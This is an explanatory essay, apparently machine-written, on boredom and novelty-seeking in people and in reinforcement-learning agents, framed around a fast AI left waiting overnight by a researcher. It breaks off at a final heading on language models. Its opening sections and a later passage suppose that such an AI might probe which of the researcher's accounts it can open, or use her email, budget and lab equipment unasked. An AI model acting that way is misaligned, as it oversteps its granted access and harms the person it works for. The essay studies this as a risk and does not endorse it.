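# Boredom and novelty-seeking in a tireless AI running far faster than humans

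## Boredom, novelty drives and the question about a fast AI

Boredom signals that the present activity is not worth continued attention and pushes whoever is bored to change it. Psychologists study it mainly in humans, and some computer scientists have built versions of it into learning programs to make them explore more and learn faster. An AI that thought much faster than any person, never tired and did not age would face the same push in circumstances no human has experienced.

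Suppose an AI does a hundred hours of thinking for every hour on the clock and keeps running while it waits for messages. While arranging chemical tests for a researcher, it asks her which of two laboratories she prefers. If she answers five minutes later, the AI has had eight hours and twenty minutes to think, roughly a working day. If she has gone to bed and answers after eight hours, it has had 800 hours, a little over a month. These are hours of subjective time, meaning time measured in the AI's own steps of thought. The term does not imply that the AI experiences anything.

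An AI with a human-like dislike of monotony might spend that month rechecking its earlier work or inventing mathematical puzzles. It might also write to the two laboratories or to strangers, or try out which of the researcher's accounts it can open. Some of these activities would trouble nobody, but others would trouble the researcher a good deal. Dislike of monotony alone would give the AI a reason to do any of them rather than wait, but no reason to choose one over another.

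### Boredom, apathy, fatigue and curiosity

Trudel, Risko and colleagues, in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (2025), define boredom as the feeling of wanting but failing to engage the mind. Andreas Elpidorou, in *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, calls this wanting "thin" because bored people strongly want to stop what they are doing but often cannot say what they would rather do. He sums up the content of boredom as the command "Do something else!" The alternative need not be pleasant. *On the Function of Boredom* (2013) gives the example of a driver on a long road who looks attentively at a dead animal on the verge. The paper explains the driver's interest by the contrast with what came before, since a bored person will choose a different state over a better one.

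Boredom differs from apathy, which is a loss of motivation, because a bored agent wants to be engaged. An apathetic AI would sit through its 800 hours and do nothing. A bored one has some standard that the wait fails to meet, which is why Elpidorou, in *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, calls boredom a kind of cognitive disappointment. According to Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, an agent can be bored only if it has a desired level of mental engagement, a way to monitor its present level, and a way to compare the two. A thermostat does the same with temperature, but most software has no such mechanism for engagement. A web server can wait a year for a request without any internal quantity drifting out of range, so monotony alone, however long, does not produce boredom in a machine. Someone has to build the standard in, or training has to produce it.

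Fatigue, which here means a rising cost of continuing, is harder to distinguish from boredom because both make people stop. *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* describes effort as tracking what an action costs, and boredom as indicating that the action yields too little information or reward. Researchers disagree about where the cost of fatigue comes from. *Operational drift* (2026), a critique of research on mental restoration, points to glutamate that builds up in the prefrontal cortex during long, demanding work and raises the cost of mental control. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, doubt that any resource runs out. They propose that fatigue signals the value of pausing to replay past experience and work out its consequences, while boredom signals the value of looking for something new.

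Agrawal and colleagues review an experiment that gives some reason to keep the two states separate. Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted people in the middle of a vigilance task, a long and uneventful watch for a rare signal. Some participants rested, some carried on, and others switched to one of three different tasks. Afterwards, the rested group did best at the original task and the group that had carried on did worst. Those who switched did better the less their interim task resembled the vigilance task. If monotony had been the only problem, switching tasks should have helped about as much as resting.

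An AI that never tires has no build-up of glutamate or anything like it, but it can still be bored, because boredom depends on how little an activity yields and can grow even in an agent with unlimited stamina. If Agrawal and colleagues are right, even a tireless machine could have something with the function of fatigue, since it too may sometimes do better to stop acting and reconsider what it already knows.

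*Boredom and curiosity* (Seiler and Dan, 2024) compares boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. A lack of information drives people away from dull surroundings, while a specific gap in their knowledge draws them towards whatever would fill it. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, 2022) built the second kind of behaviour into a simple agent in a grid world, where certain locations set off curiosity about a target elsewhere on the grid. The agent headed for the target and lost interest once it had reached it. It also learned to return to the locations that had set off its curiosity, which suggests that an agent can keep seeking out things that make it curious even when each discovery satisfies its curiosity.

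An observer often can't tell whether someone is acting out of boredom or curiosity. Seiler and Dan describe a patient in a crowded waiting room who leafs through a magazine and stops at an intriguing headline. The patient may have picked up the magazine out of boredom and kept reading out of curiosity. Both count here as novelty drives, meaning built-in tendencies, in a person or a machine, to seek new situations for their own sake.

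### Behaviour without a verdict on feeling

In *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, Elpidorou concludes that boredom can occur in animals and even in machines. He identifies boredom with a role in an agent's mental life: registering unsatisfactory engagement and moving the agent to restore satisfactory engagement. On this view, anything that fills the role is boredom, whether neurons or circuits carry it out, just as a structure for sitting on is a chair whether it is made of wood or marble.

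From here on, unless feeling comes up explicitly, "boredom" in a machine means an internal signal that rises while the screen stays the same and makes the AI more likely to drop the wait and do something else. Researchers already use the word this way. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018), a paper from the company Araya, reports that agents with a boredom mechanism consistently outperformed other curious agents at learning a model of their world. That result doesn't depend on whether the agents felt anything. Many readers will still object that boredom in people is unpleasant, and those who think the unpleasantness is essential will say that a program without feelings only behaves as if bored. Whether a machine could feel bored is an open question, but the answer doesn't change how the waiting AI behaves.

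Even if people and machines are bored in exactly the same functional sense, facts about how far bored people will go do not carry over directly to machines. Much of the force of boredom in people comes from its unpleasantness, but in a machine it has to come from a number chosen by a designer or shaped by training, and that number could be tiny or enormous.

### How a machine comes to seek novelty

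Most machine versions of boredom and curiosity belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the program is in some *state*, such as a position in a maze. It takes an *action*, such as a left turn, receives a numerical *reward*, and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, with later rewards discounted to count for less than immediate ones. Many programs estimate the value of every action in every state, meaning the total discounted reward expected from that point on. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Agrawal and colleagues use, updates the estimate after every step by moving it a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If the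 only reward lies at the exit, the last turn before the exit gains value first, then the turn before that, and over many runs the value spreads backwards through the maze.

The method works poorly when reward is rare. Until the program first stumbles on the exit, every path it tries earns zero, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers can help by adding an *intrinsic reward*, which the system generates for itself in addition to any task reward. For example, the program might give itself a fraction of a point whenever it enters a corridor it has seldom visited. This reward shrinks with repeated visits, so the corridor loses value and the policy shifts towards corridors it has visited less. The result looks much like boredom, though nobody has written a boredom routine. Because the program maximises the sum of the two rewards, a larger intrinsic reward makes it give up more of the task to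 explore new corridors. Designers have tried many other quantities in place of the visit count, and the choice matters a great deal.

### Wanted for its own sake, or as a means

An agent has a *terminal* goal if it pursues something for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal if it pursues something as a means to something else. Suppose the waiting AI opens a price database it has never looked at before. If it does so only because the prices will help the researcher choose a laboratory, it has no reason to open another database once it has them. If it has a built-in reward for novelty, opening the database is worth something in itself, and knowing the prices doesn't make the next unopened database any less attractive. The two AIs would behave identically at first, but once nothing useful remained to be found, only the one with the novelty reward would have a reason to keep opening databases.

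Seiler and Dan draw a related distinction in people between instrumental curiosity, which seeks information that soon leads to a reward, and non-instrumental curiosity, which has no such link to a present reward. The boredom that Agrawal and colleagues model serves an instrumental purpose. They calculate an action's worth by adding its expected reward, given what the agent already knows, to a *value of information*, which is how much the knowledge gained should improve later choices. An agent that could calculate this exactly would explore only as much as its other goals warranted. But they note that the exact calculation is usually intractable, so practical systems use a rough substitute for the value of information, typically a measure of how uncertain the agent still is about an option.

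A novelty drive may begin as a shortcut to useful knowledge, whether it was evolved or designed, and then work as a terminal goal, because the drive can persist after the benefit has gone. Much of the disagreement about what a fast AI would do with such a drive arises because some people have in mind novelty as a means to knowledge and others novelty as an end in itself.

### Larger interventions, harmless distractions, or no drive at all

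One prediction is that the drive would push the AI towards ever-larger interventions in the world. Elpidorou made a version of this prediction in a 2020 Scientific American article, *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* He argues that autonomous learners will probably need something like boredom, because without it they could get stuck on a single stimulus or learn the same fact repeatedly. An advanced AI's demand for engagement would then grow quickly, while its opportunities might not. Confinement, a common proposal for keeping such a system safe, would make this problem worse unless the people confining the AI also found ways to entertain it.

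Elpidorou's evidence for the danger is that bored people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank. These cases show that boredom can end in destruction, but not how often it does, and he himself describes the push that boredom gives as neither good nor bad. His claim that bored machines "will misbehave" is therefore stronger than his own account of boredom supports.

The rival prediction is that the AI would settle on harmless distractions. It could spend the researcher's night composing music, setting itself problems or running simulated worlds, using some electricity. This could happen because the novelty drive works as intended and these activities satisfy it, or because the drive malfunctions and fixes on meaningless variation that keeps registering as new. Neither outcome is necessarily harmless, since an AI absorbed in puzzles may neglect its work or want more computers to run them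 on.

Both predictions hold only if the drive persists, and it might not. A developer who wants a dependable worker has a reason to leave it out. Danckert and Elpidorou expect robots capable of boredom to be less efficient workers but more independent learners, and buyers will differ in which they choose. An AI that can alter itself might remove the drive because it keeps interrupting other projects, or keep it because it leads to discoveries.

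Which of these happens depends heavily on how the drive is computed. A reward for reaching rarely visited states fades as the AI explores them, while a reward for failed predictions can continue for as long as something unpredictable is in view. It also matters whether the boredom signal rises with each step of thought or with real time. In the first case, the researcher's five-minute delay is like a day of staring at the same screen; in the second, it barely raises the signal. The AI's behavior is also limited by the sources of novelty it can reach. If it has only a chat window and its own memory, it has to look for something new in its own thoughts. If it has the researcher's email, a budget and remote control of laboratory equipment, it can use those to look for novelty while she sleeps.

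## What boredom does in people

Psychologists largely agree that boredom prompts people to stop what they are doing, but they disagree about what causes it. Proposed triggers include having a better use for one's attention, having nothing left to learn, trouble concentrating, and a lack of meaning. An AI designed to get bored would do so in different situations depending on which trigger its designer copied.

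### What sets boredom off

The mental processes that people need for demanding work can serve only a few tasks at a time. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues built a theory on this limit in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013). Using these processes for one task means giving up others, and the value of the best alternative is the task's opportunity cost. According to the theory, the mind keeps weighing the present task against that cost, and people feel the result as effort, fatigue or boredom.

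*Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated workday, gives daydreaming as the main example of an alternative to the current task in Kurzban and colleagues' theory, since it is immediately rewarding and always available. Suppose a clerk values careful copying at 5 points a minute and daydreaming at 3, so she keeps copying. As she gets used to the work, close attention adds less, and once its value drops below 3 her mind wanders. A bonus payment should bring her attention back, which it couldn't do if she had run out of mental fuel. But most of the examples Kurzban and colleagues give are vigilance tasks, and their theory doesn't clearly separate boredom from fatigue.

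Agrawal and colleagues keep the idea of opportunity costs but say a theory should also specify which alternative creates the cost and why the cost grows with time. For boredom, they say the alternative is exploring. Their example is like a choice between two slot machines. One always pays 1 point. The other's payout starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 point at random each round, whether or not anyone plays it. Its expected payout stays at 0, so a player who considered only expected payouts would never play it.

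However, the range of the other machine's possible payouts keeps widening. After four rounds there is a 5 in 16 chance that it has overtaken the steady machine, and after sixteen rounds the chance is about 40 per cent. Trying it once loses the player 1 point on average. If it is ahead, the player can stay with it, and otherwise the player goes back. After four rounds, one try brings an average gain of about 0.44 points for each later round, so it is worthwhile if at least three more rounds remain. After sixteen rounds the gain is about 1.17 points, and one remaining round is enough. In the model, boredom grows with the value of trying the other machine.

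The same arithmetic explains why people explore more when they know that a game will last longer. Agrawal and colleagues approximate the value of information as gain multiplied by need. Gain is how much the information would improve a choice, and need is how often the agent expects to face that choice again, with later occasions counting for less. A longer game increases need, which makes information more valuable.

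Agrawal and colleagues draw much of their evidence from three experiments by Geana and colleagues (2016). In the first, participants predicted the next number in a series. In one version the numbers clustered around a fixed average, which people could learn, and in another the researchers told them each number beforehand. Boredom ratings were higher when predictions had stopped changing, a sign that people were no longer learning. In the second experiment participants could switch between versions, and they spent the most time on the learnable one even though knowing the numbers in advance paid better. The third gave everyone the same gambling task but promised some of them a more interesting task afterwards. Those people found the gambling more boring and explored more within it, although they could not move on early.

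Westgate and Wilson, in *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), instead trace boredom to problems with the present activity. People get bored when its demands don't match their mental resources, so that they cannot keep their attention on it, or when it serves no goal they currently care about. Across 14 studies with 1,364 participants, difficulty concentrating and lack of meaning each predicted boredom separately, and people with both problems were the most bored. Experiments supported this account. For example, tying a charitable donation to a dull task made the task less boring. In a ten-minute air traffic control simulation, people who found the task far too easy or far too hard were the most bored, whereas frustration rose with difficulty.

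In this theory, novelty-seeking is only one of several responses to boredom. Someone with attention to spare should want something new or complex, but someone who is overwhelmed should prefer something easy and familiar. A person who finds a task pointless may need a different goal, or a reason to care about the present one. People also make dull work harder by setting time limits or inventing rules, which can relieve boredom without switching tasks.

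Geana's third experiment supports the opportunity-cost theories, because the gambling task was identical for everyone and only the alternative differed. Westgate and Wilson could reply that looking forward to something better made it harder to concentrate. Both accounts can also explain boredom with tasks that are too hard. Background noise makes people more bored with a comprehension task, which looks like a failure of attention, but Agrawal and colleagues can say that the noise lowers the value of trying by making success less likely. Milyavskaya and colleagues (2019) found that a boring task raised people's fatigue ratings more than an effortful one did, which is awkward for Agrawal and colleagues' theory. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rating scale was poor or that mind-wandering is itself tiring. Their theory will be hard to refute until researchers can measure boredom and fatigue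 without self-reports.

### What bored people choose

People often respond to monotony by choosing whatever is less monotonous. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* describes experiments in which people repeatedly chose between two options, one with more varied sensory stimulation than the other. Participants came to avoid the more monotonous option, and this bias correlated with how bored they said they were. The result held in separate laboratory and online experiments. The best predictor of a person's choices was the entropy of the stimulation they had experienced, which is roughly how varied and unpredictable it had been.

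Monotony can also lead people to choose something unpleasant. In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) ran 11 studies in which people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think, and participants typically did not enjoy it. In one study, they could press a button to give themselves an electric shock they had already tried. According to *Study*, a magazine report in The Escapist, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed it at least once. The researchers set aside one participant, who pressed it 190 times, as an outlier.

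Fox and colleagues objected in *Is thinking really aversive?* that these figures are less dramatic than they sound. They noted that 57 per cent of participants never shocked themselves, and only 17 per cent did so more than twice. Since a shock lasts a second or two, nearly everyone spent nearly all of the 15 minutes thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had expected people to enjoy thinking, and that participants got little enjoyment from it even when they had time to prepare and choose a topic. Both points can be right, because many people dislike having nothing to do but most of them still put up with it for 15 minutes. The shock study had no comparison group with something to do, so it cannot show how many people would have pressed the button anyway.

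Later work reproduced the behaviour but cast doubt on the explanation. In the experiments reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, between 63 and 89 per cent of participants shocked themselves. Prompts that steered some people towards pleasant thoughts and others towards unpleasant ones changed how they rated the thinking period but had no statistically significant effect on the shocks, so escape from unpleasant thoughts is unlikely to be the main motive. Longer monotony may produce more shocks. When Havermans and colleagues (2015) made people watch an 85-second clip of indoor tennis on repeat for an hour, more than 90 per cent shocked themselves, 22 times on average. That number is hard to explain by a desire for information alone, because the twentieth shock can teach a person very little. It fits better with the idea that people wanted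 stimulation of almost any kind.

*Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) describes three experiments in which Bench and Lench tested whether bored people prefer a change even when it is for the worse. In the first, 55 students looked at the same neutral pictures repeatedly, then chose between more of the same and a new set showing unpleasant things like cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half chose the unpleasant set, and the more bored they were, the more likely they were to choose it. Because the only new set in that experiment was unpleasant, a second experiment with 150 people offered two new sets, one neutral and one unpleasant. The researchers bored some of the participants for about 12 minutes, and these people chose the unpleasant set more often than the others did and reported a stronger wish for novelty.

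The third experiment bored 145 people with either pleasant or unpleasant pictures. Over 70 per cent then chose a different set to view. This figure alone is weak evidence, because three of the four sets on offer were different and random choice would have given 75 per cent. The direction of the choices is more informative. People bored by pleasant pictures often moved to more negative ones, and people bored by unpleasant pictures tended to move to more positive ones. Lench told Texas A&M University (2025) that the work challenges the idea that people always seek pleasure. But each participant made a single choice in a laboratory, and most were students. The researchers did not check whether the new pictures relieved anyone's boredom, and looking at an unpleasant picture, such as one of a cockroach, harms nobody.

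Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2021) studied harm to others in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*. In one experiment, people watched either a dull or an interesting video with a coffee grinder and some live maggots within reach. Participants did not know that the grinder was rigged so that it could not hurt the maggots. A minority of the bored group dropped at least one maggot in, while almost nobody in the other group did. Further experiments let participants destroy part of other people's pay, and the effect of boredom depended heavily on what else they could do. When there were several other things to do, boredom increased this behaviour only in people who already had sadistic tendencies. When there was nothing else to do, boredom increased it even in people without those tendencies.

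Much of the evidence linking boredom to real-world harm concerns people who are easily bored, rather than people who are bored at the moment. *Same Same but Different*, a review of how researchers define boredom, reports a robust link between proneness to boredom and outcomes such as gambling, but no consistent link for momentary boredom. Proneness and momentary boredom correlate only moderately. People who are prone to boredom may gamble for reasons other than boredom itself, such as poor self-control.

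Bored people also do many harmless things. Workers with monotonous jobs read novels or write letters. In a brain-scanning experiment by Dal Mas and Wittmann (2017), people paid to hear music rather than sit through repetitive landscape photographs. Boredom that comes from a lack of meaning can make people more willing to give to charity. None of the experiments above shows how often boredom leads to harm in daily life, because each gave people only a few options, including something unpleasant or harmful.

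### Novelty as a reward in the brain

In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008), Wittmann, Daw and colleagues tested whether people treat novelty as rewarding when it has no practical use. Fifteen adults lay in a brain scanner and chose repeatedly among four landscape photographs. Each photograph had a fixed chance of paying £1, about one in three on average, which participants could learn only by choosing that photograph many times. Every few trials, the researchers replaced one of the photographs. Participants had seen half of the pictures in an earlier session without payoffs. The unfamiliar pictures paid no better on average than the familiar ones, and their payoffs were no more uncertain.

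From people's choices, the researchers estimated how much each person expected a picture to pay when it first appeared. The average was 41 pence for a new picture and 37 pence for a familiar one, a novelty bonus of about 4 pence. The model updates these expectations much as Q-learning does, with a learning rate *ν* that sets how far each payout moves them. If a new and a familiar picture then pay out identically, the gap shrinks to 4(1 − *ν*)^*m* pence after *m* choices of each. With a learning rate of 0.2, about 1.3 pence of the bonus would remain after five choices of each.

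The scans linked this bonus to the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. Activity there tracked the prediction error, the gap between the reward a person expected and the reward they received. The part of the error due to the novelty bonus was related to activity in an overlapping area, and this relationship was stronger in people whose choices revealed a larger bonus. A plausible explanation is that the brain uses novelty as a quick substitute for uncertainty, since unfamiliar things are usually uncertain. This substitute is unreliable when something familiar only looks new, such as an old product in new packaging.

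Scans of 15 people can show that activity in the striatum correlated with their choices but not that it caused them, and Wittmann and colleagues accept that other brain regions might have done so. The novelty bonus ranged from minus 17 to 53 per cent of a familiar picture's value, so some participants preferred familiar pictures. The experiment was not designed to bore participants, so it shows that novelty attracts people but not that boredom strengthens the attraction.

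### What keeps the drive in check

Danger can reverse the appeal of novelty. Wittmann and colleagues point out that rats avoid unfamiliar foods, presumably because some would make them ill, and that fear can make animals avoid novelty in other settings too. They conclude that an animal needs to adjust its novelty-seeking to the likely danger of unexplored options.

Fatigue weakens the drive for novelty by lowering the amount of stimulation a person needs. On Westgate and Wilson's account, a simple phone game can fully engage a tired commuter because her mental resources are as low as the game's demands, while the same game might bore her in the morning. *Feeling the force* notes that the opportunity cost theory treats tiredness from lost sleep separately from a loss of motivation, so a person may have to stop even while still wanting something new. Sleep interrupts the search for novelty,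 and a researcher who leaves her AI waiting for eight hours while she sleeps is not bored during that time.

Bodily needs compete with novelty for attention. If people weigh each activity against the best alternative, a hungry person will eventually find eating more valuable than anything new. Other people also limit novelty-seeking, because they object to being harmed and can punish those who harm them. Their conversation and company also relieve boredom harmlessly. Social rules don't always restrain bored people. *Same Same but Different* lists breaches of COVID-19 containment measures among the behaviours linked to boredom proneness.

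The drive also changes with age. Steinberg, Albert and colleagues tested 935 Americans aged 10 to 30 for *Age Differences in Sensation Seeking and Impulsivity as Indexed by Behavior and Self-Report* (2008). Sensation-seeking, the desire for new and intense experiences, rose between the ages of 10 and 15 and then declined or levelled off. *Around the World, Adolescence Is a Time of Heightened Sensation Seeking and Immature Self-Regulation* (Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues, 2018) covered more than 5,000 people in 11 countries and put the peak at 19. Self-control kept improving into the mid-twenties, so adults crave thrills less than adolescents do and are better able to resist the craving.

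Boredom itself is also more common among the young. In *Bored in the USA*, Chin, Markey and colleagues (2017) repeatedly asked 3,867 American adults over ten days what they were doing and feeling. Sixty-three per cent reported boredom at least once, and younger adults reported it more than older ones. Part of the difference came from how the groups spent their time, so older people may be less bored partly because they have arranged their lives to suit themselves.

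## How machine novelty rewards are computed, and which ones run out

Danger, tiredness and age weaken the search for novelty in people. In a machine, the formula for the intrinsic reward largely determines whether the agent seeks novelty less over time, keeps seeking it or returns to things it has neglected.

*Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015) lists three criteria of novelty from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne: how often someone has encountered a thing, how recently, and how closely it resembles things they have already encountered. Programmers have built rewards on frequency and on recency. Resemblance matters for both, because an agent can only count its encounters with a thing if it has a rule for what counts as the same thing.

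### Counting visits

A *count bonus* depends on how often the agent has met its present situation. At the *n*th meeting, the bonus is

*b*/√*n*

where *b* is a number that the designer chooses. The agent earns *b* the first time, half of *b* the fourth time and a tenth of *b* the hundredth time. The square root comes from statistics. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, explain, the variance of an estimated reward is inversely proportional to the number of visits. The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, so after 100 visits the agent's estimate is likely to be off by about a tenth as much as after one.

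Suppose an agent divides one million steps evenly among 10,000 situations. It meets each situation 100 times, and the bonus for each falls to a tenth of its starting value. Another tenfold drop would take 100 million steps in total. If a task offered a steady reward of 0.2*b* per step, the agent would do better to explore for about the first 250,000 steps, or 25 meetings with each situation. By then the bonus would have dropped to the level of the task reward, and the agent would do better to work on the task. The bonus never quite reaches zero, so an agent with no task would keep exploring for tiny rewards.

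Exact counts don't work in large worlds, because a camera image or a paragraph of text almost never recurs exactly. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the count with a method Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris published in 2023. At every visit the agent flips several simulated coins, scores each one +1 or −1, and trains a neural network to predict the scores from the situation. The flips are random, so the network's best prediction for each coin is its average score so far. After one visit that average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After *n* visits the scores have largely cancelled out, so the square is about 1/*n*, and taking the square root of that gives the count bonus again. Because the network treats similar inputs similarly, a situation that resembles familiar ones gets a high count even on the first visit.

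How soon a novelty bonus fades depends on how similar two things must be to be treated as the same. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) sorted a language model's answers into cells by content and counted the visits to each cell. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were little help in identifying new answers. With cells this coarse, almost everything soon looks familiar. If only exact matches were treated as familiar, an agent watching a counter tick upwards would earn the full bonus at every tick, because each number would be new.

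### Surprise, information and progress

Other rewards depend on the agent's predictions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, expects to reach the state *f*(*s*, *a*) and actually reaches *s*′, its reward for surprise is the prediction error

‖*s*′ − *f*(*s*, *a*)‖²

which is the squared distance between what happened and what the agent expected. This falls to zero for anything the agent can learn to predict exactly. For a fair coin, with heads scored 1 and tails 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 at every toss however long the agent watches. If one of the 10,000 situations contains such a coin, an agent that has learned everything else will find its only remaining reward there. This is the root of the noisy-TV problem, the capture of a curious agent by endless, unlearnable variation.

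A widely used variant, random network distillation (RND), changes what the agent has to predict. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) writes the reward as

‖*g*(*s*) + *c*(*s*)‖²

where *g* is a network with fixed random settings and *c* is a second network that learns to cancel its output. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same state, so the error shrinks each time the agent returns there, much as a count bonus does. A screen of random static can still keep the reward high, because each frame is a new state.

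*Information gain* measures the change in what the agent knows. If *U* stands for the agent's uncertainty about some question, the reward for an observation is

*U*(before) − *U*(after)

Suppose a program knows that a chemical sample is in one of eight drawers. Its uncertainty is three bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would find the sample. A record that rules out four drawers yields one bit. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) shows that such gains add up to the total fall in uncertainty, so the program can gain at most three bits about the sample's location, however many records it reads.

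If an agent updates its beliefs correctly, an action's expected information gain is never negative, but the actual gain can be. For example, a misleading document might leave the program less sure about the drawer than before. If the designer rewarded gains and ignored losses, the program could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly getting confused and then working out the answer again.

*Learning progress* is the improvement in the agent's predictions:

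error before learning − error after learning

An agent that starts by giving a fair coin a 90 per cent chance of heads has an expected squared error of 0.41. As it learns that the coin is fair, the error falls to 0.25. Its total reward is the difference, 0.16, and further tosses earn it nothing, although each one is still unpredictable. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* traces this kind of reward to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curiosity and boredom in machines.

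Schmidhuber later recast the idea as *compression progress*. An agent stores its history in as few bits as it can, and its reward is the number of bits it saves by finding a new regularity. A string of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones takes 1,000 bits to store until the agent notices the pattern and replaces the string with a short rule. The agent then gets a one-time reward of almost 1,000 bits. It gets no reward for random digits because they have no pattern to find.

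Schmidhuber thinks a drive of this kind explains much of human curiosity, art, science and humour. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, has reservations because some things that count as interesting under the definition do not interest people, and because people also like rewards that keep them from being satisfied too soon, a preference that often outweighs their interest in compression progress. A television serial that ends each episode on a cliffhanger is perhaps an example of such a reward, since viewers enjoy it although it holds back the information they want.

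### A bonus that grows back

All these rewards assume that a situation stays as the agent left it. Dyna-Q+, an algorithm described in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, allows for change. It gives each action in each state a bonus of

*κ*√*τ*

where *τ* is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action there and *κ* is a small constant. The algorithm adds the bonus when the agent rehearses moves in its model of the world, so the agent can plan a route back to something it has neglected. In the textbook's example, a shorter path through a maze opens after the agent has already learned a longer one. An agent without the bonus never finds the new path, and the Dyna-Q+ agent does.

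If the bonus applied to whole situations, an agent that cycled through the 10,000 situations would return to each one every 10,000 steps. With *κ* at 0.001, it would earn a bonus of 0.1 on each return, however many cycles it had completed. The bonus for a situation it had avoided for a million steps would be 1.

Some count-based bonuses also grow back, but far more slowly. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) describes the upper-confidence-bound rule, under which an agent picks the option with the highest sum of estimated reward and √(2 log *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of choices it has made and *n* is the number of times it has picked that option. If the agent stops picking an option, that option's bonus (the square-root term) rises with *t*, but it becomes only about 1.4 times as large as *t* goes from a million to a trillion.

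### What remains in the long run

The table shows what happens to each reward after very many steps in an unchanging world, assuming the agent can recognise a situation it has seen before and does not forget.

| Reward | Formula | Where everything is predictable | Where randomness remains | After a long absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | *b*/√*n* | Runs out | Runs out for each situation | No change |
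| Prediction error | ‖*s*′ − *f*(*s*, *a*)‖² | Runs out | Persists | No change |
| Information gain | *U*(before) − *U*(after) | Runs out | Runs out | No change |
| Learning progress | error before − error after | Runs out | Runs out | No change |
| Dyna-Q+ bonus | *κ*√*τ* | Grows back | Grows back | Rises without limit |

Once its novelty reward runs out, an agent would have little reason beyond its other goals to prefer one activity to another. An agent with a persistent reward would keep returning to whatever it could not predict, and one whose reward grows back would keep revisiting each activity in turn. If the AI waiting for its researcher could only check a few folders, a count bonus would soon give it almost no reason to reopen them. A Dyna-Q+ bonus would send it back to each folder in turn all night, even if nothing in them had changed.

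A novelty reward that runs out does so for a particular situation or question, and a world can keep supplying new ones. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reader who finishes a gripping novel and goes straight back to the bookshop. She doesn't buy the same book again, because she knows how it ends, but she has learned that the shop can supply another. Mathematics has an unlimited supply of new problems. An agent that could invent problems at the edge of its ability might keep making learning progress for as long as it could get better at solving them.

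Forgetting can also restore a reward that has run out. If a network's predictions about one part of the world get worse while it trains on another, the agent can make progress on the first part again. Conversely, an agent with too little ability to learn can get no reward from a pattern that exists. If it cannot break a cipher, it makes no learning progress, so it will treat the cipher like random noise even though someone else could read the message.

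### An agent built to get bored

In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yen Yu, Acer Chang and Ryota Kanai explicitly build boredom into a learning program. Their agent predicts the next state in two ways. A *forward model* uses the present state and the action the agent has chosen. A *meta-model* uses only the present state, so it predicts what usually follows. The gap between the two predictions measures how much information the agent's choice of action still provides about the outcome.

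Boredom in this system is the closing of that gap. As the meta-model learns what usually happens, familiar outcomes lose value, as food does for an animal that has eaten enough. The agent's reward is how much the gap shrinks in each round of training. Suppose moving right always leads to the same place, and the forward model is certain of this. If the meta-model at first gives that place a probability of 10 per cent, the gap is about 3.3 bits. If training raises the probability to 50 per cent, the gap falls to 1 bit and the agent receives a reward of 2.3 bits. Once the meta-model stops improving, moving right brings no reward, and the agent has a reason to try actions whose results the meta-model does not yet expect.

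Yu and colleagues compare this to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog learns where the throws usually land, and the child has to invent new throws to keep the dog learning. They argue that an agent rewarded for the gap itself, rather than for a reduction in the gap, would fall into a habit and fixate on a limited set of outcomes.

The researchers tested the agent in a simulated square with a point that pulled it in and others that pushed it away. The simulation had no randomness and no outside reward. Each agent gathered experience for 30,000 steps, then trained on it for 30,000 rounds. After training, they measured how well the agent's forward model predicted movement across the whole square. They ran each version 128 times.

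The bored agents finished with an average error of 1.24 per cent. Agents rewarded for the forward model's learning progress, with no meta-model, finished with 1.29 per cent. Agents that moved at random finished with 22 per cent, largely because the central pull captured them. A model trained on an even sample of every position and action, which no agent could have collected for itself, reached 0.84 per cent.

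The advantage over the learning-progress agent was statistically significant but small, at under 4 per cent of that agent's error. Most of the benefit came from having a suitable reward at all. Another version of the agent could not estimate long-term value, and its rewards were drawn at random from the bored agents' records for the same time step, regardless of what it was doing. Its error was still only 1.30 per cent. In this small world, rewards of roughly the right size and timing did nearly as well as rewards that depended on what the agent had just learned.

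The experiment also cannot show how noise affects boredom, since nothing in the square was random. In principle, this kind of reward should run out with or without noise, because it depends on improvement. But the meta-model learns what usually follows from the agent's own habits, so a change of habit gives it something new to learn even when the world contains nothing new. An agent might be able to exploit this by alternating between two routines. Training on a record of all past experience, as this agent does, should limit the effect.

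### Novelty bonuses in language models

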